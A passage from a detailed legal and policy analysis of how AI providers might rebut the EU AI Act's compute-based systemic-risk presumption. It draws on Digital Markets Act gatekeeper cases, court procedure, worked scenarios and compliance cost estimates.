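The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the period starts only when the breach ends, and failing to notify is probably a continuing breach. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

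### Challenging the decision in court

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a rejection under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The provider has two months from the day the Commission notifies it, plus a fixed ten days that the court's rules add for distance. Appeals to the Court of Justice are limited to points of law.

Challenging the decision in court doesn't suspend the classification. The provider can ask for a suspension, but it must have a plausible case and show that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Compliance costs rarely qualify, since courts usually treat financial losses as recoverable. The duty to protect weights might give an open-source developer a better argument if it can show that waiting for the judgment would destroy the project.

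How closely the court reviews a decision depends on the kind of mistake the provider alleges. The court decides questions of law for itself and isn't bound by the guidelines. These questions include whether safety measures can be a model's "specific characteristics", whether Article 52(3) requires proof or only serious doubt, and whether one strong domain is enough to "match" the most advanced models.

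On complex technical assessments, EU courts leave the Commission a margin of judgement and normally intervene only if it made a manifest error. But in its 2005 judgment in *Tetra Laval*, a merger case, the Court of Justice required the EU courts to check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant information, and can support the conclusions. No EU court has applied this test to AI benchmarks under the AI Act's rebuttal rules, but there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't apply.

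In Model X's case, the court probably wouldn't overturn a finding that the inconclusive hacking test matters more than the 19-point gap on the general test, because that is a judgement about risk. It might well annul the decision if the Commission had compared Model X's score from a single plain run with a rival's best-of-eight result, or had ignored the pilots. The provider can also win on procedure. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice held that where an institution has room for judgement, its duties to examine the case carefully, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons matter even more. A rejection without a draft letter would therefore be easy to challenge.

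Model X would stay in the class after an annulment. The Commission would have to decide again in line with the judgment, and could reject the arguments a second time for better reasons. Article 101(5), however, gives the Court of Justice of the European Union unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so the Court can cancel, reduce or increase them.

The court judges a decision on the facts and law as they stood when the Commission took it. By the time of a judgment, Model X might be three years behind the frontier, but that wouldn't make a 2027 rejection unlawful. The provider also can't expect to win with tests it ran for the lawsuit and never showed the Commission. It has to submit the evidence it will need in court before the Commission decides, which in practice means by the end of the period for commenting on the draft letter.

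## How a similar presumption is rebutted under the Digital Markets Act

The wording of Article 52(2) closely follows that of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), under which the Commission has decided more than a dozen similar cases. The *Digital Markets Act* regulates "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms. A gatekeeper has to follow rules of conduct for each service the Commission lists. It may not, for example, rank its own products above those of rivals.

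A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements, and the Act presumes each of them from size figures:

- It has a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes this if the company offers the service in at least three member states and has either an EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of €75 billion in the last one.
- Its service is an important gateway through which businesses reach consumers. The figures are 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
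- Its position is entrenched and durable, which the Act presumes if the service had that many users in each of the last three years.

The Digital Markets Act uses user numbers as a proxy for market power, much as the AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act lets a company argue that its user numbers are a misleading measure of its market power.

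### The two texts side by side

| Point | Digital Markets Act | AI Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| When the company argues | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
| What it files | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" its case | The same words |
| How often this should work | "exceptionally" | "exceptionally" |
| What it concedes | "although it meets all the thresholds" | "although it meets that requirement" |
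| Where the reason must lie | The "circumstances in which" the service operates | The model's "specific characteristics" |
| What it has to show | That it doesn't meet the requirements for a gatekeeper | That the model presents no systemic risks |
| Who bears the burden | The company, which has the "burden of adducing evidence" (recital 23) | The provider, in the same words (paragraph 34 of the guidelines) |
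| When arguments are too weak | When they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption | "Manifestly" appears only in paragraph 37 of the guidelines |
| What happens to weak arguments | The Commission may reject them | The Commission must reject them |
| What happens to strong arguments | The Commission may open a market investigation | The Act has no rule |

The Commission seems to have taken the language of paragraphs 34 and 37 from the Digital Markets Act, so its practice under that Act is a good guide to what the language means.

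Under the Digital Markets Act, a company accepts that its numbers are above the thresholds but disputes what they indicate. A provider using the capability ground likewise accepts its FLOP count but disputes its model's capabilities. This similarity supports the Commission's decision to allow that ground, although Article 52(2) of the AI Act is worded differently on what the provider concedes. An opponent could answer that the legislator changed the wording on purpose.

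Under the Digital Markets Act, arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumption lead only to a market investigation, in which the Commission collects evidence from other companies before it decides. A company has had to do more to rebut the presumption without an investigation. According to the General Court's judgment in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the Commission asked in some decisions whether the arguments "clearly and comprehensively" showed that the company didn't meet the requirements.

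The AI Act has no investigation of this kind, so the phrase in paragraph 37 seems to set the test for the whole case. A provider can argue that meeting this test is enough to rebut the presumption. An official could object that the Commission borrowed a test for opening an inquiry, and that final acceptance should require the stronger proof.

### Rebuttals that succeeded

In September 2023 the Commission designated six gatekeepers for 22 services and left four other cases open, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide and Seek* recounts. It also immediately accepted the rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser. The companies later won the four open cases, so seven of the 29 services avoided designation. Successful rebuttals have therefore not been extremely rare, at least under this law, even though it allows them only "exceptionally".

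| Service | How the Commission decided | Time from notification |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Accepted at once, September 2023 | About two months |
| Apple's iMessage; Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | Accepted after an investigation, February 2024 | About seven months |
| TikTok Ads, X Ads | Accepted at once, May 2024 | About ten weeks |
| X (the social network) | Accepted after an investigation, October 2024 | Seven and a half months |
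| Apple Maps, Apple Ads | Accepted at once, February 2026 | About ten weeks |

All five investigations that the Commission opened on this basis in 2023 and 2024 ended in the company's favour. Silicon Republic quoted the Commission as saying it opened the four Apple and Microsoft cases on 5 September 2023 because the arguments "deserved an in-depth analysis". Pinsent Masons' *European Commission closes four Digital Markets Act investigations* dates the decisions to 12 February 2024, just over five months later and close to the Act's target.

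Bing and Edge had more than enough users to trigger the presumption, partly because they come with Windows, but both were much smaller than the market leader. Bing had 3.6% of all online search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. Edge had 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. In the email cases, the presumption was probably easier to rebut because a business can write to a Gmail or Outlook.com address from any other email service.

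Rivals can also go to court when a rebuttal is accepted. Opera, which makes a competing browser, sued to have Microsoft Edge designated under the Act, and lost in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*).

### Why the rebuttal for TikTok failed

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, after at least four meetings with officials. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, and ByteDance replied a week later. The Commission designated the company on 5 September, close to the Act's limit of 45 working days, without opening an investigation. ByteDance sued, and the General Court dismissed the case on 17 July 2024.

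ByteDance didn't dispute in court that TikTok exceeded the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the required number. The case was about whether ByteDance's arguments were good enough to call the presumptions into question.

**Low European revenue.** ByteDance argued that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion and that its high market value came mostly from China. The Commission dismissed the turnover as irrelevant because the company met the alternative threshold based on market value. The court found this to be a legal error, since low turnover could help rebut the presumption in combination with other evidence. But ByteDance's other evidence failed because money made in China can pay for growth in Europe, and the company hadn't shown that anything prevented this. The court therefore upheld the decision, since the error couldn't have changed the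 outcome.

ByteDance said that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no ecosystem of connected services that kept users in. The documents it cited only repeated the claim. The court accepted that a company need not take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption, but ByteDance could have listed its services and explained how they connect without taking such steps. TikTok had also reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram, whether or not it had an ecosystem.

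**Users who also use other platforms.** Here ByteDance had good data. About 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% also used Facebook, whereas only 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's used TikTok. ByteDance concluded that TikTok didn't lock its users in. The court gave three reasons for rejecting this:

- Using several social networks is normal. In ByteDance's own data, more than 65% of the users of every network used two others, so the figure didn't set TikTok apart.
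- Facebook and Instagram are older and larger, so one would expect most TikTok users to have accounts there already.
- The data didn't show how much people used each platform. The Commission had found that users, especially young ones, spent more time on TikTok.

TikTok was half the size of Facebook and Instagram, which the court didn't consider small, particularly for a service that had grown so fast. ByteDance told the court that TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The court refused to consider this figure because ByteDance hadn't given it to the Commission, and added that the nine platforms included YouTube, which belongs to a different category of service. ByteDance also cited the decision on Bing and Edge, but it had filed no comparable data on TikTok's share.

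ByteDance pointed to its low advertising revenue per user and to how little businesses did on the platform. The Commission again called this irrelevant, because online advertising is a separate service under the Act. The court found that this was a second error, since advertising is one sign of how much a platform matters to businesses. But ByteDance's data on business activity covered only "registered" business users. Registration was voluntary and had started in 2022 in only some member states, so the data left out most businesses on TikTok.

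ByteDance pointed out that Meta and Alphabet had copied TikTok's short videos and grown quickly, and that many users had left TikTok. The court answered that an entrenched position needn't be "unassailable", and that more people had joined TikTok than had left. Competition from other gatekeepers didn't help ByteDance either, because the Act mainly aims to give companies that aren't gatekeepers a chance to compete.

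**The purpose of the law.** Finally, ByteDance argued that the Act should help challengers like TikTok, and that designation would burden it with compliance costs. The court held that the Commission could ignore this argument because it didn't address any of the three presumptions. The same reasoning counts against general complaints about the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

ByteDance also complained that the Commission hadn't let it comment on several points. It was right about one of them, because the Commission had never told ByteDance that it thought the company had an ecosystem. The court still didn't annul the decision, because the Commission's other reasons were enough to support it. A company in this position has to show that it could have defended itself better, so that a different decision can't be ruled out. An AI provider that never received a draft decision letter should therefore tell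 the court exactly what it would have written in reply.

### How high the standard is

ByteDance argued that doubts, or evidence that looks convincing at first sight, should be enough. The General Court derived a stricter test from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the Act. The arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is called into question.

The judgment also limits the standard of proof the Commission can demand. The Commission had asked for "convincing" evidence in one passage, and the court wrote that this would have been too strict if it had meant evidence that conclusively disproves the presumption. The evidence must therefore do more than raise doubt, but it need not be conclusive.

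A company doesn't need figures for every argument. Under Recital 23, the Commission should consider only evidence that relates directly to the size criteria, but the court held that evidence can do so without containing numbers. It also held that the recital's list of evidence is not complete. For the presumption of an entrenched position, the only item listed is the number of years the company met the thresholds. If nothing else counted, no company could rebut that presumption, even though Article 3(5) allows it.

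ByteDance appealed, and 15 judges of the Court of Justice heard the case on 12 May 2026. Its lawyers argued that the company only had to "call into question" its status, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). They also repeated the argument about people using several platforms. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

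On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, the opinion would keep the "high degree of plausibility" requirement and add that the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". It would also interpret the word "may" strictly, so that the Commission must open an investigation if a company's arguments are good enough. However, the company would have to file all its evidence with the notification and could add nothing later.

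Schrepel, who studies competition law, criticizes the origin of the "high degree of plausibility" standard. A search of 1,061 judgments found the phrase in only one, the judgment under appeal. In ordinary competition cases, the authority carries the burden of proof, and a company may present new evidence in court. Schrepel attributes the reversal of these rules to the design of the Digital Markets Act rather than to a mistake in the opinion.

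The opinion isn't binding, and it covers only part of ByteDance's appeal. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, more than three years after the designation. ByteDance's request to suspend the designation in the meantime failed in February 2024.

### What carries over to AI models

The Commission will probably read paragraph 37 of the guidelines in light of the ByteDance judgment. On that reading, Model X's general test result is a strong argument, but its inconclusive hacking test is the kind of easily identifiable weakness the Advocate General had in mind.

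The reasons ByteDance lost also suggest some practical rules. A provider should test whether a weakness it reports is specific to its model, because a weakness shared by all the leading models proves nothing. It should report on all the relevant areas, since ByteDance's data on a small group of businesses didn't count for much. It should also say which ground each piece of evidence supports. ByteDance had given the Commission a table of competitors under the heading of the "important gateway", and the court wouldn't let it use the same data to argue that its position wasn't entrenched. If Model X's cyber results bear on both the capability ground and the risk ground, the notification should cite them under both.

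#### Late evidence

The strict rule on late evidence would be much harsher for AI providers than for platforms. A platform knows last year's user numbers when it notifies, but Model X's provider has to notify before it has a model to test. If "with its notification" had the same strict meaning in both laws, a provider that notified on time could never rely on test results.

There are two good arguments against that reading. The General Court justified its strictness by the short time the Commission has to designate gatekeepers, and the AI Act sets the Commission no deadline. The court also refused to read the older law in a way that made a presumption impossible to rebut. A rule that excludes all measurements would come close to doing that, although forecasts would still count. The Commission has said that it may consider new information under the AI Act, but a court that took the strict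 view could undermine that promise.

#### No second stage

Under the Digital Markets Act, an official who finds a company's arguments plausible but incomplete can open an investigation. Under the AI Act, the official has to accept or reject them, or leave the case undecided while asking for more information. The burden of proof makes rejection more likely in borderline cases. Microsoft might have lost its case for Bing and Edge under such a system, because the Commission wasn't ready to accept its arguments after two months.

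Waiting for a decision also burdens an AI provider more than a company contesting gatekeeper status. Microsoft had no gatekeeper duties for Bing during the investigation, and even a designated gatekeeper has six months to comply, but Model X's provider must meet the extra duties while it waits.

#### Fixed figures and a moving frontier

The Digital Markets Act has an annex on how to count users, whereas there is no agreed way to measure an AI model's capabilities. Companies still dispute their user counts, as ByteDance did, but those disputes are about facts from a past year.

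The size ratios from the gatekeeper cases can't be applied to AI models' capabilities either. Services ten or 25 times smaller than the leader avoided designation, and a service half the size of its rivals was designated. But a model that scores 150 on Epoch AI's index isn't 90% as capable as one that scores 166, because the scale has no meaningful zero. The number of months a model lags behind the leading models is a better equivalent, but the gatekeeper cases don't indicate how many months would be enough to rebut the presumption.

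TikTok's rapid growth counted against ByteDance because it suggested that the platform would matter more in future. The provider of Model X, by contrast, can fairly argue that the model's position will only get worse, because a finished model falls behind as its rivals improve.

The Digital Markets Act handles change better than the AI Act, even though user numbers change more slowly than AI capabilities. A gatekeeper can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation when the facts change substantially, and the Commission must review each designation at least every three years. In April 2025 it removed Facebook Marketplace from Meta's list because the service no longer had 10,000 business users. A provider whose rebuttal fails under the AI Act has no similar right to ask for reconsideration.

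## Whether the presumption can be rebutted in practice

No rebuttal under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, whether pending, accepted or rejected, is publicly known as of early December 2026. The procedure has been open since August 2025, when providers first had to notify the Commission. For now, the best way to judge a provider's chances is to look at which kinds of model could be trained above 10^25 FLOP without being among the most capable, and what their providers would gain by arguing this.

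### The public record

No attempt to rebut the presumption is publicly known, but some may have been made. Few companies would publicize a successful rebuttal, since it means they convinced the Commission that their model isn't among the best, and they would have even less reason to publicize a rejection. The Commission must publish its gatekeeper decisions under the Digital Markets Act, but the AI Act doesn't require it to publish decisions on rebuttals. The EU courts do publish a notice of each new case, and no provider is known to have sued over a rejection.

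Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could help outsiders tell whether any rebuttal has succeeded. The Commission's main guidance pages for providers don't mention such a list, and it is unclear whether one exists yet. A model's absence from a published list would be hard to interpret. If an analyst estimates that a missing model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission may have accepted a rebuttal. But the estimate may also be wrong, the provider may never have notified the Commission, or the Commission may have withheld the name to protect a trade secret. A model's removal from the list would be a clearer sign that a rebuttal succeeded, because a model stays classified as having systemic risk until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments.

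Without published decisions, each provider also has to work out the standard for itself. ByteDance could cite the Commission's reasoning on Bing and Edge, though it didn't help. The first AI providers to file a rebuttal have nothing comparable to cite, and later ones won't either if the Commission keeps its reasons confidential.

### What the AI Office asked in August 2026

The AI Office's requests for information of 24 August 2026, titled "Simple request for information", are the best public evidence of how it approaches classification. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office must therefore have decided beforehand which companies to treat as providers of such models, presumably based on their notifications and its own research.

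A provider that contests its classification should expect the longer set of questions, because the extra duties still apply while it waits for a decision. If a provider above the threshold receives only the basic questions, that isn't a sign that the AI Office agrees its model is harmless.

In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received the requests, but didn't name them. The Commission asked how they keep people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Neither account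 mentions a question about rebuttals.

The Commission didn't send requests to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. This fits the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice. A provider with a borderline model can use such a dialogue to find out which tests the office takes seriously. However, only a decision ends the extra duties, and the two-week deadline keeps running during the dialogue.

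Mätzler also reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These matter for rebuttals because much of the evidence is inside the provider's company. An engineer who knows that the company deliberately tuned a pilot badly, or left its best score out of the filing, now has an official place to report it.

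The Commission is currently focused on other problems. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how they affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Officials dealing with those problems may take a long time to decide whether a mid-range model is slightly less capable than its training compute suggests.

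### An inefficient or failed training run

On the merits, the strongest candidate for rebuttal is a model that was trained with a lot of compute but performs poorly. Its provider can explain what went wrong, and a compute threshold doesn't distinguish good training runs from bad ones.

Wasted compute alone rarely makes a model bad enough, though. In the formula by Ho and colleagues, capability grows only with the logarithm of compute, so a model can lose a lot of compute and still perform fairly well. To fall a full year behind an otherwise identical rival (0.55 units on their scale), a provider would have to waste

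1 − 1/e^(0.55 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 96%

of its compute. With the lowest and highest values they found for the gain from compute, the figure ranges from about 94% to 99%. A company that used a third of its chips badly therefore has no case on that basis. The provider needs a more serious failure, such as poor data, an architecture that didn't work at scale, or post-training that it never finished.

Providers don't need to rebut the presumption for some failed training runs. If a run collapses and the provider restarts from scratch, the compute used in the first run normally doesn't count towards the threshold. A provider that permanently stops a run at 6 × 10^24 FLOP never reaches the threshold, though it should tell the Commission it has stopped if it has already notified the model.

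The main obstacle to rebuttal is timing. A company doesn't spend tens of millions of euros on a model it expects to fail, so it can't honestly forecast failure when it notifies the European Commission before training. If the results disappoint, they arrive months after the notification, and the company depends on the Commission to accept late evidence. Acceptance is least certain if the company filed no arguments with its notification.

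A cautious provider could solve this with a conditional argument. It would say in its notification that it expects a strong model, name the scores below which it would consider the presumption wrong, and ask the Commission to reassess the model if the results fall below them. The Commission might answer that such a filing doesn't contest anything yet, but the filing takes very little effort and gives the provider something to refer to later.

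### A narrow model such as a video generator

The provider of a video generator could avoid Article 52(2) altogether by arguing that its model isn't general-purpose. If it succeeded, none of Chapter V would apply, including the documentation and copyright duties that remain after a successful rebuttal. The provider would also be in a better position on the burden of proof, because it wouldn't start with a legal presumption against it. The 10^25 presumption is in the Act, but the test for a general-purpose model is only an "indicative criterion" in the guidelines.

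The criterion expressly covers models that generate video from text. The European Commission chose the types of output on its list because they allow models to create content flexibly for many distinct tasks. Exceptions are possible for models that lack "significant generality", but the provider of an ordinary text-to-video model would have difficulty claiming one because the Commission uses such models as an example of generality.

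The main question is what counts as a distinct task. A provider could argue that its model performs one task, turning descriptions into video clips, and that an advert and a cartoon differ only in subject. The Commission could reply that advertising, animation and teaching are different uses, and that a model able to make clips on any subject isn't specialised.

Research on recent video models favours the Commission. In 2025 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that the video model Veo 3, given an image and an instruction, could outline objects, detect edges and solve simple mazes, though nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks. Such abilities make a video model look less like a one-task model.

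The argument should work for a model that only sharpens existing footage or only animates a presenter's face, because such a model resembles the Commission's example of a model that can only transcribe speech. The argument probably fails for a general text-to-video model, so the provider would have to rely on the risk ground and deal with the problem of harmful manipulation.

A provider that relies on this argument and doesn't notify takes a large risk. If the Commission disagrees, the provider will have missed its deadline and been in breach of its duties since the model met the condition. It would be safer to notify while disputing that the model is general-purpose, and to include the Article 52(2) arguments in case the Commission rejects that point. Nothing in the Act seems to prevent this.

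### A capable model that trails the leaders

Amazon's Ergo is a useful real example because anyone can download and test it, and Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. But Amazon doesn't appear to have published Ergo's training compute, and a model's capability is a poor guide to its compute, so outsiders can't tell whether Ergo took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If it didn't, Amazon has no presumption to rebut.

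A six-month gap is borderline, and the provider's position is worse if the Commission compares the model with the frontier on the date of notification. A model 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December matches the best models of about 9 June. If the provider had notified in early June, before a few months of training and some weeks of testing, the finished model would have matched the best models available at notification, which would confirm the presumption.

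For a trailing model, the outcome may depend more on the comparison date than on any test. The Commission could defend the earlier date by arguing that a provider knowingly building a model as good as today's best should prepare for that model's risks. The argument for comparing a future model with its future rivals seems better, but a provider with a gap of only six months shouldn't rely on it.

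Most models above the threshold but behind the frontier are probably trailing models like this one, so whether rebuttals matter in practice will depend on how these models are treated. Under the current wording, a model less than about a year behind the frontier has little chance of rebutting the presumption. A developer that is always six months behind the leaders will therefore tend to have every model it releases classified as posing systemic risk.

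### An ageing model: Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a language model with 405 billion parameters, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024. Meta's paper on the model reports 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the architecture formula gives the same result:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The rules for general-purpose models didn't apply in 2024. If they had, a rebuttal on the capability ground would almost certainly have failed. Meta's paper compared the model with two of the best closed models of the time:

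| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 73.8% | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.0% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59.4% |

The largest gap, 8.3 points on GPQA, is smaller than the margin of error for a 198-question test, about 10 points either way. On MATH, Llama scored higher than Claude. Meta also publicly presented the model as a rival to the leading closed models, and an official would only have had to quote the announcement.

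Meta could have offered evidence on the risk ground, because it had run the kind of uplift studies that this ground requires. In the cyber study, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking challenges with and without the model, and the researchers found no significant benefit. A study of planning chemical and biological attacks likewise found no significant benefit over using the internet alone. These results are real evidence, but finding no significant benefit in a small study falls far short of proving there is none. The studies also didn't cover loss of control or harmful manipulation, which are two of the Code's four risks.

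A rebuttal filed today would have very different prospects. Epoch AI's index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a close match for Llama 3.1 405B at release, 130 points, while the best models of October 2026 scored slightly above 166. Llama 3.1 405B is therefore well over two years behind. The model also predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would give Meta a specific characteristic to point to. (An official might object that age isn't a characteristic of the model, but the training recipe certainly is.)

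Meta may get the chance to file such a rebuttal. Because the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same date. If the transition period also covers notification, as the wording suggests, Meta could notify in July 2027 and attach its arguments. The Commission would then compare a three-year-old model with the leading models of 2027, so Meta would have a very clear case on capability.

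This would give the older model a fresh assessment only because its provider was allowed to wait, which the legislator surely didn't intend. Suppose another provider had released a model with the same compute and scores in September 2025. That provider would have had to notify at once. If its rebuttal failed, or if it didn't file one, its model would still be in the class in July 2027, and no dedicated procedure exists to remove it.

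All of a provider's versions from one pre-training run count as the same model, so a provider can't rebut the presumption by arguing that an older version is obsolete while it sells a much improved version from the same run. It has to rebut the presumption for the best version.

### What a rebuttal costs and what it saves

No public figures exist for the cost of the Article 55 duties, but the Code of Practice indicates what they involve. Its Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of that commitment, the provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These are mostly fixed costs. The study takes the EU principle of proportionality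 into account, but even a small company has to assign all four responsibilities.

A hypothetical example shows how the incentives differ between companies. Suppose Model X's provider needs 15 people for the extra duties, at €200,000 each, or €3 million a year, and expects to offer the model for two years. Its training run uses 8,000 chips for 90 days, which is 17.3 million chip-hours, or about €35 million at €2 an hour. Each year, the duties cost about 9% as much as the training run.

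The rebuttal costs much less. The largest hacking test uses 42 billion tokens, which would cost €210,000 at €5 per million, and with lawyers and staff the total might be €500,000. The provider has to comply while it waits, so if the Commission takes eight months, the provider will have spent €2 million of the €6 million, and a successful rebuttal saves the remaining €4 million. Filing is then worth the money if the chance of success is above one in eight.

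A large developer that already has a safety team for its best models might spend only €500,000 a year to cover a weaker model as well, or €1 million over two years. It would spend a third of that while waiting for a decision, so a successful rebuttal would save about €670,000. Spending €500,000 on the rebuttal is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75%.

The companies with the most models above the threshold have the least reason to contest the classification. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, so they have already paid the fixed costs of compliance. A rebuttal is most likely to come from a newcomer or an open-source group with a single model just above the threshold, but such a developer is also the least able to pay for a thorough comparison with six rivals.

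A provider whose model is far enough behind others to rebut the presumption may already qualify for the Code's exemptions from outside testing and from the security commitment, so rebuttal would save it even less.

Disclosure is a smaller deterrent than it may seem, because every provider of a large closed model has to document its architecture, training process, data, compute and energy consumption for the authorities whether or not it attempts a rebuttal. A rebuttal adds pilot results, plans for post-training, and a detailed account of the model's weaknesses. Companies will hesitate most over the account of weaknesses, because a leak would be embarrassing and the Commission could compare it with their advertising.

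Admitting that their model is behind the best ones hurts some companies more than others. It would be awkward for a start-up that is raising money on the promise of overtaking OpenAI. A company that sells a cheap model to businesses can say openly that the model is a year behind and good enough for processing invoices. Some customers might prefer a model that isn't classified as having systemic risk, since they wouldn't have to wonder what that label means for them.

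### How easy rebuttals should be

Law firms tend to describe the right to contest the presumption as real but entirely dependent on the Commission's judgement. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* says that the provider presents substantiated arguments and the Commission makes the final decision. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* distinguishes rebuttals based on capability from those based on risk, and notes that the Commission admits compute is an imperfect proxy. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* observes that the Commission gave no exhaustive method for determining systemic risk, but describes the indicative criteria as helpful.

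The lack of a set method matters most to a lawyer advising a client. A company can comply with a numerical threshold, but it can't know in advance whether its evidence will meet a standard that an official applies case by case. The company also has to prove an absence, which is hard because a low test score shows only that the testers didn't bring out a capability, not that the model lacks it. This is why a large gap on many tests is stronger evidence than any single result, and why the risk ground is so unattractive.

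Researchers who study compute as a tool of regulation often see the threshold as a first filter. Lennart Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because regulators can measure it early and at little expense, but that other evidence should determine what a developer has to do. On this view, rebuttals should be routine, because the threshold deliberately catches too many models and capability tests then release the harmless ones. The Commission took advice of this kind from a pool of experts that the Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated from September 2024 to June 2025, and one of the pool's six reports was about training compute thresholds.

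The Act doesn't quite work as a filter, because under Article 52 the duties apply before any closer look at the model, and a provider escapes them only "exceptionally". Some lobbyists have asked for an optional capability-based alternative to the compute thresholds, but they admit that benchmarks currently saturate and change too quickly to be relied on alone.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold may miss dangerous models. If a small, efficient model is more capable than its compute suggests, the remedy is to designate that model or lower the threshold. Keeping a weak model in the class because it used a lot of compute doesn't address that risk. It therefore doesn't easily follow that the Commission should apply the threshold strictly, though some people who share Hooker's concern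 conclude this.

A better argument for strictness is that high training compute can indicate a model's potential as well as its present ability, while test scores measure only present ability. A large model with little post-training may score badly today and much better after a few months of inexpensive reinforcement learning, whereas a small model has less room to improve. A provider can answer this argument with a forecast or test that assumes strong post-training.

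Distrust of companies' figures is another reason to be strict. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The letter's signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want full enforcement. But verification would also help honest providers, because an AI Office that can run the tests itself could accept a good rebuttal with confidence. Without that ability, it will be tempted to reject anything it can't check.

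### Changing the threshold instead

A provider can also leave the class without saying anything about its model if the Commission raises the threshold by a delegated act under Article 51(3). The Commission first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. The act takes effect only if neither objects.

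EU policymakers began to consider updating the threshold after the Chinese company DeepSeek became prominent in January 2025, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but gave a lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

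In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the European Commission hadn't committed to one. That spring, a footnote on the Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* said the threshold was "currently under review". The Commission doesn't appear to have published a draft since then, and it hasn't named a new figure.

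The obvious candidate for a higher threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which California uses in its law on frontier models. It would remove Model X and probably most other trailing models from the presumption. But Kaplan has said that some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Unless the Commission's counting method gives much higher figures than Anthropic's, a 10^26 threshold would exclude some of the most advanced models, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one.

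Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the threshold, without saying in which direction. EU legislators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model as capable as a 10^25 model of that time would need only about

10^25 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

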